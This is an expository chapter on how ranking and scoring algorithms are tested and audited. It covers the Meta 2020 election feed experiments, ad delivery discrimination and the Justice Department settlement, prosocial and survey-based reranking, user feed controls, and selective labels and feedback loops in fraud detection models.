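### The 2020 election experiments on Facebook and Instagram

The largest feed experiments took place inside Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, around the 2020 US presidential election. According to the project's own statement, *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, 2023), outside academics chose the questions and designs, Meta could reject these only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and the company could not censor the findings. Three experiments changed consenting users' feeds from late September to late December 2020.

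In the first study, Andrew Guess, Neil Malhotra, Jennifer Pan and their colleagues gave some users a feed with the newest posts first. More than 20,000 people took part on each platform. The group that kept the algorithm spent 73 percent more time on the platforms each day than the average monthly user. The chronological group spent 37 percent more, which was about a fifth less than the algorithm group. On Facebook, the chronological feed increased the share of content from untrustworthy sources by 68.8 percent, from a base of 2.6 percent. It also increased political content by 15.2 percent and reduced uncivil content by 43 percent. Measures of polarisation and other key attitudes did not change significantly.

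The second experiment removed every reshared post from Facebook feeds. This cut political news by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6 percent. People also knew less about the news, because they had been getting reliable stories through reshares too. Again, political attitudes didn't change significantly.

The third study, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), tested the "echo chamber" theory that people become more extreme by hearing mostly from their own side. For the treated group, Facebook demoted all content from friends, pages and groups that shared the participant's politics. Among 23,377 users, these sources supplied 53.7 percent of what the control group saw and 36.2 percent of what the treated group saw. Neutral sources filled more of the freed space than opposing ones did. The treatment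 did not detectably change any of eight attitude measures, and the study was precise enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each.

Another part of the project, summarised in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023), tested the effects of leaving Facebook or Instagram altogether. Of 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, a random 27 percent were offered $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the election. Leaving Facebook lowered people's knowledge of recent news by about 0.1 standard deviations and improved their emotional state by 0.06. It had no significant effect on polarisation. Like earlier experiments in which people quit social media, this one can't isolate the effect of the ranking, because participants gave up the whole product.

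### Why the results differ

Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on political attitudes on either X or Facebook, and neither experiment changed affective polarisation. Political views changed only when the X experiment switched the algorithm on, which the Facebook experiments did not try. These findings are all consistent with a feed mainly changing whom people follow. Testing this on Facebook would require people who have never used its ranked feed, and there are probably few of them.

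Short exposure is a weaker explanation for Facebook's null result. Seven weeks on X were enough to change users' views, while three months on Facebook had no measurable effect. Longer exposure might still affect party loyalty and affective polarisation, which tend to change slowly.

About half the posts in the X sample were political, compared with 13.5 percent of what participants saw on Facebook. The two projects classified posts differently, but the gap is so large that people on X probably did see more politics. X's algorithm produced an effect of 0.12 standard deviations, which is about the smallest effect that Nyhan and colleagues could rule out.

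The results of the two studies of Twitter and X also seem to conflict. Milli and colleagues found that engagement-ranked tweets made readers feel worse about their opponents, but in the other study, seven weeks of the algorithmic feed left affective polarisation unchanged. Milli and colleagues asked for reactions straight after each tweet, and such reactions may fade. The company could also have changed its ranking algorithm in the months between the studies.

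All of these experiments changed the feeds of individual users and left everyone else's alone. They can't measure the effect of publishers and parties rewriting their posts to suit the ranking, which the Polish party told Facebook it was doing. If a ranking leads people to write angrier posts, users with a chronological feed see those posts too, so comparing the two groups doesn't measure the change.

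### The emergency changes at Facebook

There is also a dispute about the baseline used in the Facebook experiments. Around the election, Meta introduced temporary measures it called "break the glass", which it had designed for extraordinary circumstances. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) count 63 such changes to the news feed during the chronological experiment and note that its published report did not mention them. Using a separate dataset from Meta, they found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24 percent in this period.

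The emergency changes seem to account for about half of the algorithm's advantage in protecting people from untrustworthy content. The chronological feed had 68.8 percent more of this content than the algorithmic feed, so the algorithmic feed had about 41 percent less. If the emergency changes alone cut the algorithmic feed's share by 24 percent, the ordinary algorithm would still have had about 22 percent less than the chronological feed. This calculation is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the dates don't match exactly.

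The effect on the attitude results is harder to estimate. Nyhan and colleagues measured all their survey outcomes after election day, and Meta's *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day* (2021) says that many of the measures stayed in place until the inauguration in January. People in the control groups were therefore using a feed that Meta had deliberately made calmer, which would have made any harm from the normal ranking harder to find. A later paper from the same project suggests that the measures were powerful. As Iyer reports, views of the most widely shared misinformation fell almost to zero in the two weeks before the vote, at about the time Meta was introducing the measures.

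The argument has since widened to include whether academics should work with platforms on such terms. González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, strongly reject the charge that the project gave Meta control over how researchers coded their variables. In *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, the critics object to the reliance on Meta's classifiers and the failure to mention the emergency changes. Michael Wagner, the outside academic who observed the project, called the studies rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence.

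Good experimental practice does not rule out this problem. The researchers registered their plans in advance, but platforms don't have to register changes to their algorithms. Independent studies face the same risk. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that X could have changed its ranking during their experiment without their knowledge.

### Who gets to see an advertisement

Platforms also rank advertisements. Audits of ad ranking can use a legal standard that the feed experiments mostly lacked, because US law prohibits discrimination in housing and employment advertising. The advertiser chooses who may see an ad (targeting), and the platform decides which of those people actually see it (delivery). Delivery can skew the audience even when the advertiser targets everyone.

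This happens because ads compete in an auction for each space on a user's screen, and the platform favours ads that it expects the user to respond to. In a made-up case, an advertiser offers $1 per click on a job ad, and the model predicts a 2 percent chance of a click from a man and 1 percent from a woman. Showing the ad is then worth 2 cents for him and 1 cent for her. If a rival ad is worth 1.5 cents for both, he sees the job ad and she is excluded completely, even though the difference in predicted interest was moderate.

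Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues tested this on Facebook in *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019). Using only an advertiser's account, they bought sets of ads with identical targeting, ran them at the same time and varied the content. Facebook's reports to advertisers gave the sex of the people reached but not their race, so the team used North Carolina's public voter records, which list race. They uploaded lists of Black voters from some areas and white voters from others, so that the location of each view indicated race. They then swapped the areas to check that geography wasn't responsible for the results.

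In the most extreme cases, ads for lumber industry jobs reached an audience that was 90 percent male and 72 percent white. Ads for supermarket cashier jobs reached an audience that was 85 percent female, and ads for taxi jobs reached one that was 75 percent Black. Ads with larger budgets also reached a higher share of women.

The team tested whether the skew came from Facebook responding to users' clicks, such as men clicking on pictures of lumberjacks. They made stereotypically male and female images almost completely transparent, so that people saw a blank but a computer could still read the picture. The ads were skewed in much the same way as with visible images. Users couldn't have been reacting to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's software must have been classifying the images and predicting in advance who would be interested.

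The US housing department charged Facebook with discrimination, including in ad delivery, a few days before the study appeared. Ali and colleagues added a public measurement of the problem that others could repeat.

### What the settlement made Meta measure

In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta and announced a settlement the same day. The department alleged that Meta's algorithms for choosing who receives housing ads relied partly on traits protected by the Fair Housing Act. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the act. According to the department, Meta also stopped using its "Special Ad Audience" tool for housing ads and developed a Variance Reduction System.

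This system compares the people who have seen a housing ad with everyone who was eligible to see it under the advertiser's settings. If the two groups differ in sex or estimated race, it adjusts the ad's bids to narrow the difference. Meta doesn't ask Americans their race, so it estimates racial make-up from surnames and postcodes. Suppose half of an ad's eligible audience are women, but women make up 62 percent of those who have seen it. The variance is 12 percentage points, and the system would bid less for women and more for men.

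In January 2023 the Justice Department and Meta agreed on targets for the end of that year. The variance had to be no more than 10 percent for 91.7 percent of covered housing ads when measured by sex, and for 81 percent when measured by estimated race. The trade publication Marketing Dive reported that an outside firm, Guidehouse, would check compliance.

The U.S. government confirmed in a letter to the court that the agreement on targets extended the settlement to June 27, 2026. Court oversight was due to end that day, and unless it was extended, Meta no longer has to meet the targets. The Fair Housing Act still applies to Meta.

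The measure covers only the platform's part in the process. If an advertiser's choices produce a mostly white eligible audience, an ad shown to the same mix of people has a variance of zero. The system also counts who saw an ad rather than who got the home.

The feed experiments and the advertising audit compare outputs, such as the tweets a ranking selected or the people an ad reached, and none required an explanation of the model's internals. Even the test with transparent images, which revealed part of the mechanism, did so through its choice of inputs. Meta's remedy likewise corrects an ad's audience without establishing why the model showed the ad more to one group. A feed is harder to correct this way because no law specifies what share of its posts should be conservative.

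## Ranking by something other than engagement

To rank a feed by a standard other than engagement, a platform has to turn that standard into a number for each pair of post and viewer. Platforms usually do this by surveying a few users and predicting how everyone else would have answered.

### Turning survey answers into a ranking

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how Facebook surveys viewers of its short videos. Each day, Facebook asks viewers in randomly chosen sessions to rate how well a video matched their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5. It weights the answers to correct for differences in who tends to respond, then converts each one to yes or no.

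Next, Meta trains a small model to predict those answers. Its inputs include the main ranking model's predictions about the viewer's behaviour, so it learns which patterns of behaviour go with a good rating. It can then score videos for people who never saw the survey.

The third step adds this score to the ranking formula. In the earlier made-up example, the holiday photo scored 0.235 and the provocative opinion 0.290 under Twitter's revised 2023 weights. Suppose the survey model predicts a 60 percent chance of a good rating for the photo and 40 percent for the opinion. With a survey weight of 0.5, the photo scores 0.535 and the opinion 0.490, so the photo moves to the top. The opinion stays first at any weight below 0.275.

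Meta compared the new ranking with the old one in a test on more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4 percent, low ratings fell by 6.84 percent and total engagement rose by 5.2 percent. The ratings were likely to improve if the model worked at all, since Meta had trained it on the same kind of question. The rise in engagement is more informative because it means the old formula, which was built to capture engagement, was missing some of it.

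When the model predicts that a video matches someone's interests, it is right only 63 percent of the time, up from 48 percent for Meta's earlier rule of thumb. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) also reports gains in satisfaction and watch time, but its test on a short-video platform lasted seven days, which may be too short to judge such a change.

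### Quality signals and the long run

The evidence for ranking by something other than engagement comes mostly from a 2024 paper by Cunningham and colleagues, based on a workshop of 18 people that included staff from seven large platforms. Many platforms use quality signals, which are scores for a post that don't depend on the viewer, such as how likely it is to be clickbait. Facebook removed some of these signals from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month those users were more active than others, but after two years they were less active.

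YouTube saw something similar when it lowered the scores of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos. Watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was rising relative to a comparison group. Platforms typically test a change for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. In both cases, a test that short would probably have favoured the ranking that did worse later, even by the company's own standard of keeping users active.

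Five of the seven platforms were already using survey answers about individual posts. Several had at least one survey model whose predictions correlated with long-term retention, though this was not true of every survey. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for the link. Meta has since reported, in its 2026 account, that retention improved, but it gave no figure.

One platform put the correlation between predicted and actual survey answers at about 0.2, so the predictions account for only about 4 percent of the variation in them. The wording of the survey also matters. "Worth your time" is a low standard, so most people choose 4 or 5 out of 5, which explains why one YouTube survey had options running up to "absolutely outstanding".

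Another possible signal is whether users return to something later. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports that Pinterest, where people save images for later, trained a ranking model to predict which images users would save and come back to. In a two-month test with about 12 million users in each group, clicks on revisited images rose by roughly 1 percent. Coming back to an image days later is still engagement, but it is less likely to be an impulse than a first click.

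### Moving hostile posts down the feed

Outside researchers have also tested a goal of their own, making political opponents dislike each other less. Piccardi and colleagues tested this on X in the summer of 2024 with their browser extension, and published the study in Science in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. They used a language model to check each political post for eight attitudes, including partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices or partisan violence, and counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four.

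The participants were Democrats and Republicans whose feeds contained at least 5 percent political posts. After three days without changes, the extension altered the feeds of randomly chosen participants for seven days. In one experiment, with 727 people, it pushed hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91 percent. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts, which raised exposure by 23 percent. All effects below are measured on scales from 0 to 100, relative to participants whose feeds stayed the same.

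| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Anger while using the feed | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness while using the feed | −3.68 | +4.38 |

Opposite changes to the feed had opposite effects of about the same size, which makes a fluke less likely. But the estimates of warmth are imprecise, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the first runs from 0.15 to 4.06. The final survey took place the day after the experiment, so it doesn't show how long the warmer feelings lasted. The effects on emotions were no longer detectable by then. Time on X, reposts and likes did not change significantly.

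Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a longer test of five ranking methods on Facebook, Reddit and X, lasting six months around the 2024 election. They chose three of the methods through a competition and two themselves, and applied them with a browser extension. The 9,386 participants included a control group.

Two of the methods promoted posts that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning, and one of them also demoted insults and moral outrage. Another replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes of the two parties. The remaining methods either replaced political posts with ones a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value, or added news from 95 credible outlets of varied politics.

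Averaged over all five methods, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by about 1.5 degrees out of 100, partly because they felt cooler towards their own side. Only two methods had a significant effect individually. One added news, and the other promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones. With ten main outcomes to test, one result at the 5 percent level could be due to chance. But all five methods moved polarisation in the same direction, and the average effect was similar in size to the one Piccardi and colleagues found.

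These results don't contradict the 2020 Facebook study that demoted like-minded sources and found no effect, because that study could rule out only effects at least four times as large as these.

Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X, so ranking for other goals doesn't always reduce usage. The feeds improved slightly by the researchers' standard, but participants reported slightly worse experiences, mainly with the added news and the stereotype-defying posts. Stray and colleagues expect polarisation to fall further if a platform changed its ranking for everyone, because publishers would adapt to it, but nobody has tested this.

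### An editor's target mix

A newspaper may want its recommender to reflect editorial judgment as well as clicks. Kruse, Shimizu and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift*, adjust a trained recommender towards a chosen mix of topics without retraining it. Their method, NAILS, corrects the predicted probability that a reader will click on an article:

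new score = old probability × (target share of the category / current share of the category)

The current share is the category's fraction of all predicted clicks across all readers. Suppose entertainment now gets 40 percent and politics gets 10, and the editor wants 20 percent for each. The multipliers are then 0.5 for entertainment and 2 for politics. For a reader with a 6 percent chance of clicking on an entertainment story and a 2 percent chance of clicking on a political one, the scores become 3 and 4, so politics ranks first. A reader with chances of 10 and 1 percent gets scores of 5 and 2 and still sees entertainment first. The method then rescales the scores to add up to 100 percent, and another setting lets the editor apply only part of the correction.

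Kruse and colleagues tested this on records from the Danish newspaper Ekstra Bladet. They used the mix of articles that editors had made available to readers as a stand-in for the editors' wishes. Adjusting towards that mix made the ranking slightly better at predicting clicks, while aiming for equal shares of every category generally made it worse. The mix across all readers moved towards the editorial target, but individual readers' lists stayed far from it. An older method that builds each list article by article came much closer. No readers saw the new lists, so their reactions are unknown.

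### A written objective

Category shares can't express a goal such as demoting conspiracy theories, because a conspiracy video may be about the same subject as a sober one. A language model can help because it can read what a video claims. In *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) gave three models summaries of ten videos that a person had watched and 30 that YouTube recommended next, and asked the models to rerank the recommendations.

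One prompt asked only for a good match with the viewing history. The other also asked the model to broaden the range of topics and views and to demote conspiratorial or extreme videos. For people with right-leaning histories, the table shows how often a conspiratorial or extreme video ranked above one that was neither. In YouTube's own order, this happened 48 percent of the time.

| Model | Match the history | Match the history, with constraints |
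|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 61% | 43% |
| Qwen3.8 | 62% | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50% | 24% |

In this test, which was also offline, the constraints removed most of the gain in relevance, though the results still matched or slightly beat YouTube's order on that measure. The percentages depend on imperfect labels. Two human annotators often disagreed about which videos were problematic, and by their adjudicated labels, 38 percent of the videos that the automatic classifier flagged were false alarms.

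Matching a viewer's history could mean matching its subject or its politics. To separate the two, Ghasemian and colleagues built artificial histories, each on one subject and from one political extreme. The candidate videos were either on the same subject but from the opposite extreme, or on other subjects but from the viewer's own side.

For abortion and immigration, the models gave more weight to a video's subject than to its politics. They ranked same-subject videos higher in at least 71 percent of comparisons, even though these videos opposed everything in the viewer's history. For elections, that figure fell to between 33 and 63 percent, and the models tended to favour the viewer's own side, although the prompt didn't tell them to. Election videos often also discuss immigration or the economy, which makes subject a weaker guide. When all the candidate videos shared one subject, every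 model promoted those that matched the politics of the viewer's history. Someone who writes such a prompt could therefore set a different ranking policy for each subject without knowing it.

### Is this just another proxy?

A predicted survey answer is still a proxy, and it too can become less reliable once a system optimizes for it. Some users also game the alternatives to engagement by reporting or blocking accounts to push down posts they oppose, and platforms have had to limit the effect of such signals.

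Companies can game surveys too. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a platform could try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question whose answers justify a controversial demotion. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. The charge of paternalism fits the polarisation experiments better. Their participants had consented to the research, but a platform that applied the same ranking to everyone would be trying to change its users' attitudes without being asked.

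Engagement ranking is also somebody's choice, and keeping it means favouring the impulsive self in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. Random surveys are harder for outsiders to game than clicks because the platform decides whom to ask. A company can also check a new signal against results it did not train on, as Facebook and YouTube did when they tracked activity for months. These are good reasons to doubt that one proxy is as bad as another. They don't settle who should choose, since users and society may want different things. The tweets that people told Milli and colleagues they wanted were still about as hostile to political opponents as the ones engagement ranking picked.

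### What user controls change

Platforms could let users choose the ranking themselves. Stanford University (2025) presented the study by Piccardi and colleagues as a sign that people might one day control their own algorithms. Meta has already tested simpler controls with its users.

*Shape Your Feed* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes feedback buttons that a language model writes for each post, so that users can object to a particular sub-topic or style. In a test over several months in the United States and Canada, the buttons alone drew more clicks but did not significantly change how often people dismissed or disliked posts. When Meta also used the feedback to rerank the feed, dismissals fell by 1.7 percent and dislikes by 2.7 percent.

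Instagram's "Your Algorithm" shows users a list of their inferred interests in plain words and lets them edit it. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 393 users judged about 88.5 percent of the listed interests accurate. Of the interests they rejected, 41 percent reflected content they had viewed without being interested in it. The readable list made it possible to measure how far a working system falls short of its users' own standard, but it covers only some of what the recommender has learned.

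When people added interests, Instagram showed them a matching video the same day for 79.6 percent of those interests on average. Switching off the parts of the system that act on edits lowered a nearly identical measure by 33.5 percentage points, so the edits account for roughly two fifths of the matches, and the rest would have appeared anyway. The existing filter for removed interests evidently let some videos through, since a stronger filter cut same-day reappearances by 11.8 percent.

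Users liked 11.55 percent of the videos that matched interests they had declared and 9.90 percent of their other recommendations. But they spent 10 percent less time on the matching videos and skipped them slightly more often. Guo and colleagues did not assign these videos at random, so other differences between the videos may explain part of these gaps. Still, a team that looked only at watch time could conclude that letting users declare interests had made the feed worse.

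Few people use such controls. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* reports that platform staff at a 2020 workshop said only 1 or 2 percent of users adjusted one. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that people who rarely give feedback will mostly get the ordinary ranking. The default setting therefore matters more than the option to change it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Meta document from 2021, which found that 0.72 percent of people chose to hide like counts when they had to turn the setting on, while 35 percent left them hidden when Meta hid them by default.

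## How fraud models inherit the choices of past investigators

A bank has to decide how likely fraud must be before it stops a payment, much as a platform has to choose its ranking weights. The bank's earlier decisions also determine which outcomes its model can learn from, and that influence is harder to see.

### The price of a wrong flag

Suppose a model estimates that a payment has a probability p of being fraudulent. Stopping it prevents a loss L if it is fraudulent and imposes a cost C if it is honest. A bank that wants the lowest total cost should flag the payment when the expected loss prevented exceeds the expected cost of a wrong flag:

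p × L > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C / (C + L)

If a missed fraud loses the bank $100 and the bank puts the cost of a wrong flag at $20, the threshold for stopping a payment is 20/120, or about 0.17. If it puts that cost at $100, the threshold is 0.50. With the same model, the bank would stop a payment with a 30 percent chance of fraud at the first threshold but allow it at the second. The operator's intention therefore lies largely in the dollar value it assigns to harming an innocent customer.

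Some published cost formulas leave out the harm to honest customers who are flagged. *A Survey of Credit Card Fraud Detection Techniques* (2016) lists one that assigns a cost of 100 to each missed fraud and 10 to every flag, right or wrong. Under this formula, flagging a transaction lowers the expected cost whenever its probability of fraud is above 0.10. Adding a cost of 50 for each honest customer flagged would raise that threshold to 0.40.

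*Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction* (2017) estimates the cost of a wrong flag from the bank's lost fees alone. It assumes that half of the wrongly stopped payments are never made on the card and that the bank would have earned 1.75 percent on them, so wrongly stopping a €100 payment costs about €0.88. If missing a fraud costs the bank the full €100, the fraud probability above which it should stop the payment falls below 1 percent. The €0.88 leaves out the harm to the customer, which someone stranded at a petrol station would probably value at more than that.

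Other companies set a quota for how many payments they flag. The payments company Ant International intervenes in the riskiest 0.5 percent of payments, as Han, Jiang and colleagues report in *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (2026). A quota also implies a cost for each wrong flag, even if nobody states it. If the least risky payment in the quota has a 5 percent chance of being fraudulent and would cost $100 if it were, flagging it makes sense only if a wrong flag costs less than about $5.

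### Why most alarms are false

When fraud is rare, even a good model raises mostly false alarms. In this made-up example, 200 of 100,000 payments are fraudulent. The model catches 80 percent of the fraud and flags 0.5 percent of the honest payments.

| | Fraudulent | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| All payments | 200 | 99,800 |
| Flagged | 160 | 499 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 99,301 |

The false positive rate, the share of honest payments flagged, is 0.5 percent. The false discovery rate, the share of flagged payments that are honest, is 499/659, or 76 percent. If fraud were ten times as common, the same model would raise 1,600 true alarms and 490 false ones, and the false discovery rate would be 23 percent.

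At $100 per fraud, catching the 160 frauds saves $16,000. The 499 false alarms cost $9,980 at $20 each, or $49,900 at $100 each. Staff time adds to this. *ChequeMark* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that reviewing one cheque alert at the Royal Bank of Canada can take 20 minutes. At that pace, 499 false alarms would take 166 hours.

Measured rates from real systems are scarce. Official statistics cover fraud but not how many honest payments banks refused. One example is the joint report on payments from 2022 to 2024 by the EU's banking regulator (EBA) and central bank (ECB). In the 2017 study, the share of flags that were wrong fell from 88 percent in the original system to 59 percent.

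A field test in *Doing good by fighting fraud* (2021) suggests that at least 61 percent of another system's fraud flags were wrong. Over three months, a large app flagged 12,474 payments as suspicious and asked those customers to verify their card. The check cleared 7,612 payments, and only 12 of these later led to a chargeback, which is a reversal after the cardholder disputes a payment. The 61 percent figure would be too high if many victims failed to report the fraud. Some of the 4,862 customers whom the check blocked may also have been honest, but the app's operator did not share the data needed to tell.

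The payments company Stripe says in *How we built it* that its system wrongly blocks 0.1 percent of legitimate payments. At this false positive rate, someone who makes 300 legitimate payments a year has a 26 percent chance of having at least one wrongly blocked, assuming the risk is independent for each payment.

American Banker's *Payment fraud continues to vex consumers and banks* reports an October 2025 survey by the research firm Javelin, in which 20 percent of 5,000 consumers said they had had a card payment declined for suspected fraud in the past year. That figure includes any declines that stopped a thief. Of the people affected, 70 percent thought such declines were necessary, so customers don't necessarily object to a cautious threshold.

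### Outcomes nobody sees

All these rates depend on knowing which payments were fraudulent, and companies find that out for only some of them. Investigators have time to check only a limited number of alerts. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) points out that for payments that investigators don't check, the bank waits for customers to complain, and some customers rarely read their statements. If the bank blocks a payment, it may never learn whether the payment was honest.

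This is the problem of selective labels, and it can mislead a model in opposite directions. Suppose two districts, North and South, each have 10,000 benefit recipients, 5 percent of whom commit fraud. In North, investigators check 900 recipients at random and find 45 frauds. In South, they act only on tip-offs, check 100 recipients and find 30 frauds.

| Recorded fraud rate | North | South |
|---|---|---|
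| Counting unchecked people as honest | 0.45% | 0.30% |
| Counting only people checked | 5% | 30% |
| True rate | 5% | 5% |

A model trained on everyone would rate North as riskier because investigators looked harder there. Its scores would send more investigators to North, they would find more fraud, and the next model's training data would seem to confirm the difference. A model trained only on the people checked would rate South as six times as risky, because its data leaves out the tip-offs.

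Blocking creates a tighter feedback loop because companies commonly record blocked cases as fraud and train the next model on those records. In *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*, Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) simulated this with more than 500,000 real applications to open accounts at a large bank. They trained models in four successive rounds and set each model's cut-off to flag 5 percent of the applicants recorded as honest.

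The true share roughly tripled between the first round and the last. Among older applicants it rose from 8 to 30 percent, while the bank's measurements would still have shown 5 percent. Each honest applicant the model blocked became a training example of fraud, so the next model flagged similar people, and those flags were recorded as correct. Setting separate cut-offs to equalise the error rates of older and younger applicants didn't reliably help, because it relied on the same records.

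Late reports have the opposite effect, making a good model look bad. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) reports that a payments platform had since closed all 20 of the flagged accounts the researchers followed up, many under fraud cases recorded after the flags. Many would have counted as false alarms when they were flagged. But closing an account is also a decision by the platform, so a closure is weaker evidence of fraud than a confirmed theft.

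Fraudsters also change their methods. In a second experiment, Pombal and colleagues added two artificial inputs that made fraud in one group easy to spot, then made them useless, as if the fraudsters had adapted. The models had relied on these inputs and neglected other useful patterns. The models that had looked best before the change were neither the most accurate nor the fairest after it.

### Paying for random checks

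The remedy is to make some decisions at random. Michael Manapat of Stripe explained in a 2015 talk, *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*, that adding randomness to a live system lets its operators evaluate the current model correctly and collect unbiased data for the next one.

In the earlier example, the bank could let through a random 5 percent of the 659 flagged payments. That is about 33 payments, of which 8 would be fraudulent and 25 honest. Each represents 20 flagged payments, so the bank would estimate that it had flagged 500 honest ones, close to the true 499. The frauds would cost $800. If each wrong flag costs $20, sparing 25 honest customers would save $500, for a net cost of $300. If each wrong flag costs $100, the experiment would save money, because the bank was flagging too many people. With only 33 payments, the estimated false discovery rate would have a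 margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

In 2026, Ant International tested a new model by having it and two older ones score payments for eight weeks without acting on the scores. The company then checked which payments turned out badly. Because the models blocked nothing, they did not affect which outcomes the company could see, but they also stopped no fraud during the test.

Random checks are more burdensome in welfare and insurance than in card payments, because there is no cardholder to report a false claim that the organisation misses. The organisation has to investigate people whom nobody suspects. If 5 percent of claimants have broken a rule, investigating a random sample of 1,000 measures that rate to within about 1.4 percentage points, but about 950 of the people investigated will have done nothing wrong.

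Random checks also have a drawback for training, because when fraud is this rare, a random sample contains very little of it. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) cites a study of credit card data in which a model learned most when investigators checked the payments it scored highest. The paper favours checking the kinds of cases the model has learned little about. Either approach may produce a better detector than random checks would for the same effort, but neither directly measures how much fraud the model misses among people it rates as safe.

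### What each label teaches

Even with a complete set of outcomes, the team training the model has to define fraud. Suppose investigators look into 1,000 claims and find 100 deliberate frauds, 250 honest mistakes and 650 correct claims. The team could use any of three labels.

| Label | Positive cases | What the model learns to find |
|---|---|---|
| Proven fraud | 100 | Cases like those where investigators could prove intent |
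| Any broken rule | 350 | People who make mistakes on forms, as well as fraudsters |
| Worth investigating | 1,000 | People whom investigators tended to pick |

With the second label, which resembles the one Rotterdam used, 71 percent of the positive cases are honest mistakes. A model could predict this label perfectly and most of the people it flagged would not be fraudsters. Flagging them is acceptable if the organisation responds by helping them fill out the form, but not if it sends investigators to search their homes. A model trained on the third label learns to imitate past investigators, including any prejudice they had. The first label comes closest to fraud, but it counts people as honest when investigators suspected intent and couldn't prove it.

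Payment companies face the same choice. A chargeback shows that a customer disputed a payment, but customers can also dispute payments they made and forgot. Card networks supply no labels for card testing, in which criminals try stolen card numbers to see which still work. Stripe had to develop its own way of labelling these payments, so its model learns Stripe's definition of card testing.

A high test score doesn't show that the labels are correct. *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on simulated company data, includes a task in which an agent must find couriers who steal orders. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra treated past enforcement decisions as proof of who was a thief. It reached an AUC of 0.932 against those labels, meaning it scored a random courier labeled a thief above a random courier labeled honest 93 percent of the time. But the enforcement history was reliable in only one direction,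 and the data contained better evidence. The prompt had recommended using the history, and the agent called the labels proxies in its notes, so the error began with the people who set the task.

### Huskey v. State Farm

In insurance, outsiders may not even be able to find out whether a model exists. Jacqueline Huskey, a Black homeowner in Illinois, sued State Farm after waiting months for the company to resolve her hail damage claim. The complaint, *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company* (2022), argues that the company's automated claims screening has a disparate impact, meaning that a practice that looks neutral burdens a protected group more, regardless of intent.

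The evidence comes from a survey of 648 white and 151 Black policyholders in six Midwestern states. State Farm asked 64 percent of Black respondents for extra paperwork, compared with 46 percent of white respondents. It paid 30 percent of Black respondents within a month, compared with 39 percent of white respondents. These are raw percentages, so differences in the type or size of claims could explain part of the gaps. The complaint alleges only "on information and belief" that an algorithm caused them, the legal phrase for something a plaintiff believes but can't yet prove.

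In September 2023 the court dismissed two of the claims against State Farm but let one proceed under the Fair Housing Act, ruling that homeowners' insurance is closely enough related to housing sales. In February 2024 another judge told the parties to identify the alleged screening tools first, noting that neither the plaintiffs nor the court knew whether the tools existed and that State Farm did not seem entirely sure either. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Notification of Docket Entry* (2025) records that the court then granted State Farm a protective order and denied most of the plaintiffs' request to compel more evidence.

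The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's running case summary, *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*, says the parties were still gathering evidence in February 2026. The court has not certified a class or decided whether State Farm discriminated. The survey, an outcome audit, found a gap that nobody has yet traced to a model.

### Models pretrained on payment histories

Fraud teams have traditionally trained boosted trees on hand-designed summaries of each customer's history, such as the number of payments in the past hour. Since 2025, several large payment companies have trained neural networks on the histories themselves. In pretraining, the network learns general patterns without fraud labels, for instance by predicting hidden parts of a record. The company then adapts the network to a task such as fraud detection using a smaller set of labelled cases.

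Stripe announced a payments foundation model in May 2025, trained on tens of billions of transactions. It raised the detection rate for card testing on large businesses by 64 percent, from 59 to 97 percent according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Stripe's Payments Foundation Model*. Visa's *TransactionGPT* (2025) predicts future payments from past ones, much as a language model predicts words. At the financial app Revolut, Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues (2026), in *PRAGMA*, used 24 billion events from 26 million user records to build one model that the company can adapt to fraud, credit scoring and marketing.

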